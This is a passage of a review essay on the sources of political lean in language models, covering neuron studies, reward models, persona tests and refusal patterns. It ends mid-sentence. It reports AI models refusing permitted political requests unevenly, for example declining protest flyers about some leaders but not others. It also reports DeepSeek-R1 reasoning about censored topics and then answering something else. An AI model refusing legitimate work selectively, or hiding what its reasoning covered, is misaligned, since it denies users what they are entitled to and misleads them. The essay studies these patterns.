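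The paper also doesn't say whether the random neurons in this control came from the same layers as the general neurons. The general neurons are concentrated in the topmost layers according to the paper's first version, and in the "middle and later layers" according to the published abstract. Freezing any neurons in those layers might limit the spread, and this control may not rule that out.

### Where the rest of the spread could come from

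In the simple formula, a model that can't change *g* should show no spread. One reason some spread remains may be that InhibitFT still trains every neuron that passed the test on two to five topics, and these neurons could link the topics. A frozen general neuron can also respond differently, even if its output weights stay the same, because earlier layers keep learning and can change its input. The search also covered only feed-forward neurons, although Kim and colleagues found political information in the attention heads.

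A further result is harder to reconcile with the paper's account. The researchers varied γ from 2.5% to 25%, freezing the neurons that passed on all six topics each time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average spread over the six training topics was:

| Neurons selected per topic | Average spread |
|---|---|
| None frozen | 0.63 |
| Top 2.5% | 0.51 |
| Top 5% | 0.42 |
| Top 7.5% | 0.42 |
| Top 15% | 0.52 |
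| Top 25% | 0.58 |

The researchers attribute the later rise to a less precise separation of general from topic-specific neurons. But any neuron in the top 5% on every topic is also in the top 25% on every topic, so the widest setting freezes all the neurons that the 5% setting does, plus others. If stances spread between topics mainly through the neurons frozen at 5%, freezing more shouldn't increase the spread again. Perhaps training made larger changes elsewhere when so much of the network was frozen, or some of the additional neurons normally limit the spread.

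Research on demographic bias gives some support to the second possibility. In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) scored neurons by how much their activations differed between prompts such as "The old neighbor knocked" and "The young neighbor knocked". They then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero. As they zeroed more, the effect on measured bias reversed direction instead of growing steadily. They attribute this to their score ignoring sign, which means it selects both neurons that push towards a stereotype and neurons that push against it. The political score also ignores sign, because it squares each difference.

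### Shared neurons without a shared stance

Because the score ignores sign, a neuron can also count as general when training on different topics shifts its activation in opposite directions. Suppose right-leaning training on immigration raises the activations of two neurons by 1 each, while right-leaning training on the economy raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. (This example is not from the paper.) Both neurons score 1 on both topics, so both count as general. But the changes for the two topics, (1, 1) and (1, −1), have a dot product of 1 − 1 = 0, so they are at right angles even though they involve the same neurons.

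Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 20,000 general neurons, more than enough to hold six unrelated directions. The researchers could check for this with the activations they already have, by averaging each general neuron's signed right-minus-left difference for each topic and calculating the cosine between topics. A cosine near 1 would indicate one general stance, and one near 0 would indicate separate stances in the same neurons. The freezing experiment suggests that the cosine isn't 0, since these neurons seem to carry part of the spread.

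Chen, Wang and colleagues found that safety training and helpfulness training used the same neurons but needed different patterns of activation. About 15,000 neurons ranked highly for both. When they copied activations from a helpfulness-trained model into these neurons of a safety-trained one, the model became more helpful and less safe. Copying in the other direction did the opposite.

Models may usually store things this way. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) sorted the neurons in a middle layer by how much each contributed to topics, to languages and to what the paper calls archetypes. Few neurons belonged mainly to one of the three, and archetypes were distinguished from topics by sets of neurons rather than by any single neuron. Archetypes and topics that often occur together in language also shared neurons. If the same holds for politics, right-leaning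 views on guns and on immigration would share neurons because the same people tend to write both. The training text could then produce a large overlap without a separate general character, which would fit the topic-level explanation.

### Politics or tone?

The overlap might not be political, because the score isn't adjusted for how much a neuron's activation normally varies. A neuron whose activation usually varies by 10 and shifts by 1 after training outranks one that usually varies by 0.5 and shifts by 0.4, although the second has changed far more relative to its usual variation. The same highly variable neurons could therefore rank highest for every topic, and perhaps for any kind of fine-tuning.

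The left and right answers may also differ in style. In the paper's example from IDEOINST, the question is whether the criminal justice system treats black people less fairly than white people. The left-leaning answer says directly that it does and cites disparities in arrests and sentencing. The right-leaning answer chooses none of the options, concedes that unfair treatment may occur, and cautions against generalising. If many right-leaning answers concede a point and then urge caution, this difference in style will appear on every topic, and the neurons that produce it will look like general stance neurons.

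That example comes from the crime data but is also about race. A model trained on such answers has received some direct training on race, so part of the measured spread may not be generalisation. This might help explain why crime produced the largest spread in Llama 3.1 8B.

For the evaluation, the model is prompted to write an answer "reflecting a leaning perspective without directly mentioning the political leaning", and to make sure that an evaluator can infer the side. The evaluator can only answer left or right. The experiments therefore measure which side a model picks when told to pick one, which may differ from its default stance. With this design, a loss of refusals probably can't account for the shifts, but the experiments also can't show whether the general neurons affect how often a model declines to take a side.

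### The missing comparison

A non-political control would help most with these doubts, but the first version of the paper lacks one. Researchers could fine-tune two versions of a model on answers with the same content, one blunt and one cautious, and score the neurons in the same way. If most of the general political neurons also passed this test, "political" would be the wrong name for them. Chen, Wang and colleagues did a similar check by repeating their search with seven preference datasets. The rankings for safety and helpfulness correlated strongly with each other, but much less with those for reasoning and information extraction. This shows that the method can distinguish between kinds of training, so the political version of the test is worth running. Terry's sports-team models and Graham and colleagues' balanced economics answers could serve as controls, though so far they have only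 been used to study behaviour.

No independent team appears to have replicated the finding that there are two types of political neuron. Replication matters because interventions on neurons don't always work in new settings. *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?* (2025) tested neurons thought to control which language a model writes in. Intervening on them reduced output in the wrong language by only 0.83% on average, and the results were unstable across models and tasks. It also changed the content of the answers, so the researchers couldn't easily control the language alone.

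*Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026) compares how models represent ideology in the US Congress and the European Parliament, so it concerns what is shared between political systems, not between topics. Tam's autoencoder features are more relevant here because several of them group a few topics together. A model organised that way would have many neurons that serve several topics but not all, and the division into general and topic-specific neurons doesn't account for them.

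Even a successful replication would not explain the original model's default left lean. The method compares two fine-tuned versions of a model, so it finds the neurons that slanted training changes, and these may not be the ones that produced the original model's left-leaning answers. Researchers could test this by adapting the neutral-average test from the section on directions to the original model's general neurons, with equally active neurons from the same layers as a control.

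## Does being a helpful assistant carry a political lean?

Developers train an assistant to be helpful, harmless and honest, and mostly don't set out to give it political views. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that harmlessness and honesty are enough to make it lean left. If so, the lean would be general, as in the global explanation, but it would be a side effect of traits that developers chose for other reasons, not the result of a political character.

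### Hagendorff's argument

The argument has five main premises:

1. The lean mostly arises in post-training, and models don't simply absorb it from internet text.
2. To train a model to be harmless, developers have to decide what counts as harm. In practice they target hate speech, harassment, misinformation and exclusion, which are central concerns of progressive ethics.
3. An honest model follows the best evidence and expert consensus. People on the far right more often reject that consensus on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, so the model contradicts them more often.
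4. Conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, but developers' guidelines don't tell models to honour these.
5. Left-wing governments and individuals tend to do better by the standard of avoiding harm. Hagendorff cites research that links left-led governments to lower inequality and better public health, for example.

Hagendorff concludes that models with this training must lean left, and that researchers who call the lean a defect are in effect arguing against harmlessness and honesty. Helpfulness plays almost no part in the argument and might even work against a lean, since a model that simply does what users ask will write a good case for either side.

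The claim about governments and individuals is more about whether a left lean is desirable than about how a model acquires one. Even if true, it can affect a model only through the training text, the example answers or the annotators' judgements.

### Whose harm, and which facts?

One objection is that both parties oppose harm but disagree about who suffers it. Opponents of abortion think it harms a child, and many supporters of tougher policing want to protect victims of crime, so "avoid harm" doesn't settle either question until someone decides whose harm counts.

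Kozlowski and colleagues found something similar inside Llama 3.1 8B. They trained three kinds of probe to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable actions in uncontroversial cases, such as lying to a supervisor about being ill. The probes remained accurate on such cases whether the model played a liberal or a conservative. The researchers then applied the probes to disputed actions that conservatives usually accept, on subjects such as abortion and gun ownership. The median probability the probes assigned to these actions being acceptable was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona, depending on the probe, and 67% to 97% under the conservative one. The model can therefore combine much the same everyday morality with either side's politics.

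Hagendorff could reply that developers in practice use the progressive definition of harm. That may be true, but then the lean depends on a choice developers could make differently, so it isn't inevitable.

Honesty also settles too few political questions to support the argument. Evidence can show that the climate is warming, but not how much a country should spend on welfare. When expert opinion does bear on policy, it doesn't always favour the left. Most economists, for instance, are sceptical of rent control.

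Some evidence also suggests that base models already lean. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to label policy recommendations that various models wrote for the United States. The recommendations from base models were mostly left-leaning, like those from chat assistants, but generally less so. Hagendorff relies on studies that found base models closer to neutral, and the results seem to depend on the method. As an earlier section described, OLMo 3's base model already had the same pattern of stances as its post-trained versions.

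Hagendorff acknowledges that models' stances vary by topic. Some variation is consistent with the argument, because harm and scientific evidence matter more on some topics than on others. The argument implies that the lean should be strongest on subjects such as climate change, and for climate change that is correct. But in the voter survey described earlier, most models fell between the two parties on guns, where the potential for harm is obvious, and were well to the left on government spending, where harm is much less direct.

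### What reward models prefer

Preference training relies on a reward model, a second model that learns to score answers as annotators would. If harmlessness and honesty have political side effects, they should appear in these scores. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) looked for them in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, using 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic and in a similar style. They tested three public reward models trained on human preferences. All three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and the gap was wider in larger models.

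To isolate honesty, they trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets, including science questions and facts from Wikipedia, and Pythia base models of three sizes. Very few of the training examples were political, and they removed those they found. Left-leaning statements still scored higher than right-leaning ones in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size.

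The table shows how far ahead left-leaning statements were on some of the topics. Each figure is the sum of the overall effect reported in the paper and its adjustment for that topic. The columns use different scales, so figures can only be compared within a column.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on true and false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 | 0.07 |
| Animal rights | 1.36 | 0.01 |
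| Renewable energy | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Gun control | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| Labour unions | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Minimum wage | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| LGBTQ rights | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Death penalty | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| Immigration | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |

The usual formula for reward models gives the probability of preferring the left-leaning statement as 1/(1 + exp(−lead)). If these scores follow that formula, a lead of 1.37 corresponds to a probability of about 80%, and a lead of 0.35 to about 59%. The small rightward tilt on taxation in the first column could be due to chance.

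Hagendorff cites this study as evidence that honesty pushes models left, but the results by topic don't fit that explanation well. Among the models trained on true and false statements, the largest gap is on labour unions, where established facts settle little. The gap on climate change is much smaller, perhaps partly because the researchers had removed the questions about climate science.

Fulay and colleagues also didn't compare their reward models with ones trained for something other than truth, so Pythia may have had the lean before they trained it. Pythia's training text, the Pile, leaned left on all eight policies that Ceron and colleagues measured. Fulay and colleagues did test whether the style of the true statements could explain the lean. A simple model that used only short word sequences reproduced the pattern on one of the four datasets, so style explains at most some of the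 result.

### Values from the base model

Later work makes inheritance from the base model more plausible. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or on Gemma, Google's open model family. Each model scored every word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love".

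The researchers then trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data. In a run with about 77,000 human preferences, the gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 preferences to remove most of the gap. Two reward models that another team had trained with a different method still had a clear gap after more than 630,000 preferences.

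Christian and colleagues also tested the moral values that Hagendorff divides between left and right. The Llama group ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma group words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Each group therefore favored some values associated with liberals and some associated with conservatives. This is evidence against a single political character in reward models, but it isn't strong, because only the difference on care clearly reversed when the researchers asked for the worst thing instead of the greatest. The other differences may reflect a preference for certain words rather than for the values they represent.

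The paper gives a formula for how a reward model changes a language model, and it can be applied to politics (the application is not in the paper). In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on topic *t*, this means

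log odds after = log odds before + β(*r*(left) − *r*(right)).

Suppose a model is equally likely to give either answer before training, the left-leaning answer has a reward lead of 0.5, and β is 4. Training raises the log odds of the left-leaning answer from 0 to 2, so the model gives it 88% of the time. A modest preference in the reward model can therefore become a firm stance. A reward lead that is the same on every topic produces a general lean, while one that varies as much as in the table strengthens some stances far more than others. Pre-training can affect the reward lead as well as the initial log odds, because the reward model also starts from a pre-trained model.

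Other evidence complicates the claim that reward models lean left. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with the survey answers of 60 groups of Americans on 493 questions. The models best matched people from the South who had less formal education, and matched groups with more extreme ideologies less well. But the method converts a model's scores for the possible answers into percentages. If the scores are close together, the percentages are nearly even, and the model will resemble any group whose members disagree among themselves, whichever way the group leans. UltraRM, one of the seven, preferred left-leaning statements in Fulay and colleagues' test.

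### Playing a centrist

If an assistant normally writes as a left-wing character, an instruction to write as a centrist should replace that character and change the assistant's stances. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested this by giving the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. They used 300 combinations of wording, answer format and language, covering 14 languages, and varied the order of the options so that a model that ignored the questions would score in the centre.

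The table shows the results for the four largest models. Left answers are a share of the economic questions, and libertarian answers are a share of the social questions. An indifferent model would score 50% on both. Strong answers are the share of economic questions on which the model chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree".

| Model | Left, default | Left, centrist | Libertarian, default | Libertarian, centrist | Strong, default | Strong, centrist |
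|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 59% | 65% | 67% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 64% | 70% | 71% | 61% | 21% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 65% | 65% | 64% | 64% | 74% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67% | 64% | 69% | 67% | 67% | 41% |

The centrist instruction made the models' answers milder but hardly changed which side they took, even though the models were able to change sides. On the test's economic scale, which runs from −10 (left) to 10 (right), Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 by default, −7.42 when answering as a Marxist and 6.94 when answering as a supporter of laissez-faire.

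Debevc and colleagues suggest that the models in effect treat their default stance as centrist. This would fit an assistant that has no partisan identity but leans in what it presents as ordinary, reasonable opinion. However, the test dates from 2001, and its centre isn't the centre of public opinion. For example, rejecting a proposition about racial superiority counts as libertarian, though most centrists would presumably reject it too. Without scores from human centrists, it is hard to say how much of the 60–70% is a lean.

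When given a left-wing authoritarian persona, the seven models above 1 billion weights gave left-wing answers to 74% of the economic questions on average, but authoritarian answers to only 48% of the social ones. Harmlessness training doesn't simply block authoritarian answers in the two largest Gemma models, which gave them to 76% and 81% of the same social questions when told to be right-wing authoritarians. The test may count as authoritarian some views that a left-wing authoritarian would reject. For example, Gemma 3 27B rejected the proposition about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality.

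### The plain assistant

Kozlowski and colleagues compared the political personas with a plain assistant more directly. In the word test from the first section, the instruction "Respond as a helpful AI assistant" raised the correlation between "liberal" and "good" from almost zero to .21, a small shift in the liberal direction. Based on the squared correlations, closeness to "liberal" accounts for about 4% of the variation in closeness to "good" under the assistant instruction, compared with 56% under the liberal persona.

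They also checked whether the personas resemble real partisan language. They measured how 33 contrasts, such as soft–hard and collective–individual, relate to one another, and how these relations differ between the liberal and conservative personas. Then they trained small word models on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, and measured the same differences between those models. Across eight language models, the correlation between the two sets of differences averaged .64.

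The plain assistant fell between the liberal and conservative personas in a steering test. The researchers steered the model along one contrast, such as soft–hard, while it rated words on another, such as good–bad, and tried to predict the effect from the relations between the contrasts. For the liberal persona, predictions correlated with the actual effects at .59 when they used its own relations, .54 with the assistant's and .44 with the conservative persona's. For the conservative persona, the correlations were .74 with its own relations, .64 with the assistant's and .57 with the liberal persona's.

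These results count against the idea that the assistant is simply the liberal persona, but they don't rule out that it has some other political character.

### Political character or side effect?

A model with a left-wing character would answer many questions the same way as an assistant whose other traits have left-wing side effects. To tell them apart, researchers need questions where party loyalty and the assistant's values lead to different answers.

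Researchers could ask the model about disputes over procedure, such as whether the US Senate should keep the filibuster, a rule that lets a minority block most bills. Harm and scientific evidence have little bearing on that question, so a model whose lean is a side effect of being a helpful assistant should have no consistent side, while a model with a Democratic character should still tend towards that party's current position. Researchers could also describe the same misconduct by a Democrat and a Republican, and see whether the model excuses one of them more readily. Questions about rent control would test the honesty premise, because a model that defers to economists should be sceptical of it, while one with a left-wing character should be sympathetic.

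An experiment could also change the assistant's values directly. Researchers would train four copies of one base model, each on a different set of preference data with no political content. One set would reward avoiding harm, another truthfulness, another loyalty and respect for authority, and a control set only clear formatting. If Hagendorff is right, the copies trained on harm avoidance and truthfulness should move left of the control, and the copy trained on loyalty and authority should move right. If all four end up with the same lean, that lean probably comes from the base model. Fulay and colleagues' experiment covers only truthfulness, and only in reward models.

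Assistant traits needn't all push a model to the left. Barmettler's referendum results suggest that caution can make a model reject both progressive and conservative proposals. Graham and colleagues also found that slanted economics answers shifted a model's stance on other topics less when they were written in an assistant's usual tone.

### What developers say they want

Several developers have published aims for how their models should handle politics, and none of them aims for a left lean. In a 2025 statement that Hagendorff quotes, Meta acknowledged that leading models had historically leaned left and said it wanted to remove bias from its Llama models and have them articulate both sides of contentious issues. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* sets the aim of no political bias in any direction for ChatGPT and describes a test based on realistic, open-ended conversations.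 Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models on OpenAI's measure. It also noted a July 2025 US executive order intended to keep "woke" AI out of government.

Anthropic says it aims for "political even-handedness" in Claude, which means treating competing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis (Fortune, 2025). According to the news report *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness*, the company uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a set of chosen traits, one of which is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as either conservative or liberal. Anthropic is thus trying to shape Claude's politics through its general character rather than topic by topic. If this works on topics that the training didn't cover, it would show that post-training can change a model's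 stances generally, though not that the original lean came from post-training.

Neutrality also seems easier to produce than the word "inevitable" implies. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two co-authors, who found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral in ways that more users trusted. Hagendorff would object that neutrality can make a model less honest, which may be true on climate change. But a model can sound neutral without changing its stance, as the centrist persona's milder answers show. Tam likewise found that a model could produce balanced completions while its internal party direction was still intact.

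Anthropic's test measures how well a model engages with opposing perspectives, so a model could score well and still have a political stance. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Claude models had graded the answers, so Anthropic repeated the test on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

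## Does refusal training create the slant or cover it?

Uneven refusals can make balanced answers look slanted, as the first section showed. If a model would give 50 left-leaning and 50 right-leaning answers, but refuses to give 5 of the left-leaning ones and 25 of the right-leaning ones, then 45 of the remaining 70 answers (64%) lean left.

The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the number of left-leaning answers for each right-leaning one:

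odds after refusals = odds before × (1 − ρ(left)) / (1 − ρ(right)),

where ρ(left) and ρ(right) are the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning answers that the model declines to give. In the example, the odds go from 1 to 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

Refusals can also hide a lean. Suppose a model would give 80 left-leaning answers and 20 right-leaning ones if it never refused. If it refuses to give 60 of the left-leaning answers and none of the right-leaning ones, 20 of each remain, and the model looks balanced in an audit. An auditor who sees only the remaining answers can't tell whether refusals created a slant, hid one or did neither.

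### Counting refusals

To apply this rule, researchers need to know which side each missing answer would have taken. This is easy when the request specifies the side. They can ask for an essay in favour of a policy and another against it, then count the refusals of each. An opinion question doesn't specify a side, so a refusal doesn't directly show which side the answer would have taken.

The two-stage method of Wachter and colleagues deals with part of this problem. They collected 105 free-text responses to each statement from each of six models: ChatGPT 3.5, Llama 3.2 1B, and a liberal and a conservative fine-tuned version of both. Another language model sorted the responses into four levels of agreement, plus "prefer not to answer". The first stage estimates the probability that a model avoids statement *i*. In its standard form (the paper misprints a sign), the formula is

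*P*(avoids *i*) = exp(αᵢ(θ − βᵢ)) / (1 + exp(αᵢ(θ − βᵢ))).

Here θ is the model's general tendency to avoid taking sides, βᵢ is the level of θ at which a model avoids the statement half the time, and αᵢ is how sharply the statement separates avoidant models from others. If θ is 1 and αᵢ is 2, the model avoids a statement with βᵢ = 0 about 88% of the time and one with βᵢ = 2 about 12%.

The second stage sets the avoided responses aside and estimates a left–right position from the rest. This is better than scoring a refusal as neutral, and it accounts for some statements being easier to answer than others. But this stage doesn't correct for a model that declines a question because of the side it would have taken. Given the 70 answers in the opening example, it would still find a left lean.

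A refusal can also come from a filter outside the model. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) counted refusals the model generated separately from error messages and stock replies, which they take as signs of an external filter. Google's Gemini refused far more often with its default safety filters on than with most of them off, so an auditor who tests only the finished product could wrongly attribute the filters' refusals to training.

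### Missing ability or a blocked side?

In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) argue that a model refuses some political questions because it lacks the internal concepts to answer from the perspective requested. Researchers usually assume that a model refuses because training taught it to. Kabir, Esterling and Dong compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Google's Gemma 2 9B, using 1,000 questions that each had a liberal and a conservative answer. They sorted the questions into 12 topics, set aside 126 for testing and used the other 874 to find steering directions.

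Each model answered under nine conditions. It played a liberal, a conservative or no assigned role, and in each case the prompt contained a liberal argument, a conservative argument or none. The researchers counted any response that didn't choose an answer as a refusal. Both models followed the role more than the argument. Gemma played either role readily, but Llama often refused to answer as a conservative. Its refusals clustered on a few topics:

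| Topic | Llama's refusal rate |
|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ rights | 22% |
| Traditional values and gender roles | 16% |
| Abortion | 6% |
| Immigration | 4% |
| Climate and environment | 2% |
| Health care | 1% |
| Social welfare | Close to 0% |

Steering the models towards conservative answers had a similar result. As the steering grew stronger, Gemma gave steadily more conservative answers, while Llama mostly refused more often. Under steering, Gemma's average refusal rate was zero and Llama's was between 5.5% and 10.5%, depending on the steering method and whether the prompt included an argument.

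Kabir and colleagues then looked for the cause with sparse autoencoders, and report that Gemma has 7.3 times as many political features as Llama. Gemma had rarely refused before, but when they set 71 of its most important political features to zero, it refused more on most topics, in one case about 17% of the time. The new responses were mostly generic safety messages. They conclude that Llama refuses because it can't reason from the conservative perspective, not because of safety rules.

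The figure of 7.3 is weaker evidence than it sounds. It compares the number of features of any kind that were active on an average test statement, presumably including many that respond to grammar or ordinary words. The paper also counts the features that were more active, or active more often, on one side's answers than on the other's. Gemma has roughly twice as many of these as Llama (334 to 368, against 157 to 167). Part of the remaining gap could come from the autoencoders, because different teams built them and the number of features active at once is partly a design choice. Tam's autoencoder for the same Llama model allowed at most 64.

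A lack of ability also makes it hard to explain why Llama's refusals varied by topic. Kabir and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to identify each statement's topic from descriptions of the active features. With Llama's features, GPT-4o mini failed on almost everything except some statements about social welfare. If a lack of political features caused the refusals, Llama should have refused on climate and health care about as often as on LGBTQ+ rights. Instead, it refused most on subjects where developers' rules against hateful content are most likely to apply. However, only about six of the 126 statements concerned LGBTQ+ rights, so the 22% is a rough estimate.

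Other studies have found that the same Llama model can take a conservative perspective. Kozlowski and colleagues reversed its associations with the words "liberal" and "conservative" with a one-line instruction, and Tam's steering produced fluent conservative arguments. A better explanation than a lack of ability may be that post-training taught Llama to treat some conservative answers as unsafe. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 refuses political content with negligible malicious intent, which fits this reading. It also found that model size had no effect on the distribution of refusals. If lack of ability were the problem, larger models should refuse less.

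The ablation is the best evidence for Kabir and colleagues' view, since it shows that damaging a model's political features can make it refuse. But the paper describes no control in which they removed 71 other features of similar strength, so the refusals might have come from general damage to the model. Another result also somewhat supports missing ability as the explanation. Both models answered less consistently as conservatives than as liberals, even Gemma, which hardly ever refused. Refusal training doesn't easily explain that, but a shortage of conservative text in the training data could.

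The results from Wachter and colleagues' fine-tuned models are consistent with either explanation. Llama 3.2 1B still avoided taking a position 12.56% of the time after training on conservative material, compared with 3.54% after training on liberal material. The original safety training may have blocked conservative answers more strongly, or those answers may have been harder for the model to learn. The two training sets may also have differed in ways unrelated to politics.

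Refusal training and a lack of ability can work together, because a model that struggles to answer will refuse only if it has learned to. To separate the two causes, researchers could suppress refusal in Llama and ask the same questions again. This should be feasible, since *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues) identified internal features that cause refusals in two chat models. If Llama then gave coherent conservative answers on LGBTQ+ rights, refusal had been blocking them. If its answers were liberal or incoherent, it probably lacked the ability to give conservative ones.

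### What Chinese models leave out

The clearest cases of political refusal come from China, where 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and require developers to prevent prohibited content. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time.

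Censored training text might explain this, because a model can't learn what the Chinese internet doesn't contain. If that were the main cause, refusals should depend heavily on the language of the question. The models did refuse more in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and foreign models was much larger. That difference narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models aren't simply worse at answering. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, was the only one released before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu think developers restrict their models to comply with government requirements, but note that an observational study can't establish this.

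It is harder to show that a model has the information it declines to give. In Pan and Xu's tests, one Chinese model identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The answer may have been an evasion, or the model may have made it up because its training data contained too little about Liu.

This question is easier to examine in DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics, each linked to at least one article that the Chinese authorities had censored. Only 12 topics produced an error message or a blank reply. For another 72, about 11%, the topic appeared in the reasoning but none of its keywords appeared in the answer. These cases were most common among topics about legal institutions, politics and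 historical events. There were none among topics about technology or the environment, or among 20 comparison topics chosen to be uncontroversial in China.

The mismatch shows that R1 processed the question but answered something else. It doesn't show how much information R1 had about the topic, because the keywords came from the prompt and the reasoning could simply have repeated them. Qiu and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 is based, and treated V3's reply as the answer that the reasoning supported. On broad social issues, R1 used the word "government" less often than V3 on 77 topics and more often on only 29. R1 made greater use of words such as "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. This suggests that R1 sometimes replaces material as well as leaving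 it out. However, V3 has its own style and probably its own restrictions, so its replies are an imperfect guide to what R1 would have written without restrictions.

Qiu and colleagues found 12 outright refusals, less than 2% of the topics, while Pan and Xu reported a refusal rate of 36% for DeepSeek. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies asked different questions and defined refusal differently. Pan and Xu counted stock phrases, such as an apology for being unable to answer, but Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blanks.

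Omissions also matter when comparing models. Noels and colleagues asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. They recorded an omission when a model left out an accusation or achievement that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Models that refused more often usually omitted less. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused most often about Chinese figures, and the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT about Russian ones. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often omitted information about them, so counting only refusals would make it look more open than it was.

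The omission rates are less certain than the refusal rates. The models that set the 80% standard were mostly Western, and some models may omit more simply because they write shorter answers. For accusations and achievements related to crimes, only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures had anything that enough models agreed on.

Political refusals also seem to be partly separate from other safety behaviour. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) almost eliminated a Qwen model's refusals on politically sensitive topics, while the model still refused harmful requests.

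### Refusals by political target

American models also refuse unevenly. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up, tested ten commercial models from six developers, according to a *Fortune* article (Osmonbekov, 2026). The Board requested the same political material about five countries that restrict political speech, including China and Thailand, and five freer ones, including the United States and Japan. On average, the models refused 34% of requests to criticise the restrictive governments and 14% of requests to criticise the freer ones.

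The models differ widely, which the averages don't show. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick each refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and all five about Thailand's king, but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five about Xi and four of five about the Thai king, while Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests. Five requests per leader is a small sample, but a difference between zero and five refusals is unlikely to be chance.

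Lack of ability probably doesn't explain the refusals, since a model that can write a flyer against Trump can presumably write one against Xi. Criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarchy appeared in Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning for nearly all of its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia. The Board ran the tests from Australia, where those laws don't apply. The model plausibly learned in pre-training which countries punish such criticism, and learned in post-training to avoid helping with anything illegal. That general rule would then produce gaps on particular topics.

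*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* found that the country concerned had no effect on refusals. The difference may come from the task, because a request for a protest flyer raises the question of legality more directly than much of the censored content in that study.

The uneven refusals in the Board's tests would noticeably change what users receive. If users requested equal numbers of flyers about each group of countries, roughly 57% of the flyers written would criticise the freer governments. But this isn't a left–right slant. *Hidden Persuaders* reports a far smaller gap between the parties, with refusal rates of 2.1% for questions about Biden's policies and 3.9% for those about Trump's. If a balanced model withheld left-leaning and right-leaning answers at those rates, 50.5% of its remaining answers would lean left.

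*Poli-Bias* found a bigger imbalance in 2026. Qwen3.5-122B answered one request and refused the other in 18.0% of matched pairs about international conflicts. Even if all those refusals had favoured the same side, and the model had answered every other request, that side would have received only 55% of the answers.

### Which slants refusal can explain

Selective refusal is a good explanation when the slant consists of missing answers. It can explain why a model criticises one president but not another, or writes an essay for one side of a dispute but refuses to write one for the other. It can also explain some hedging. In the steering experiments on Mistral and Llama, for instance, "neutral" or "subject" sometimes replaced political words in the last layers.

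It can explain a strong lean in the answers themselves only if the model declines a lot. Suppose a balanced model withholds nothing but right-leaning answers. If it withholds a share *R* of all its answers, the left-leaning share of those that remain is

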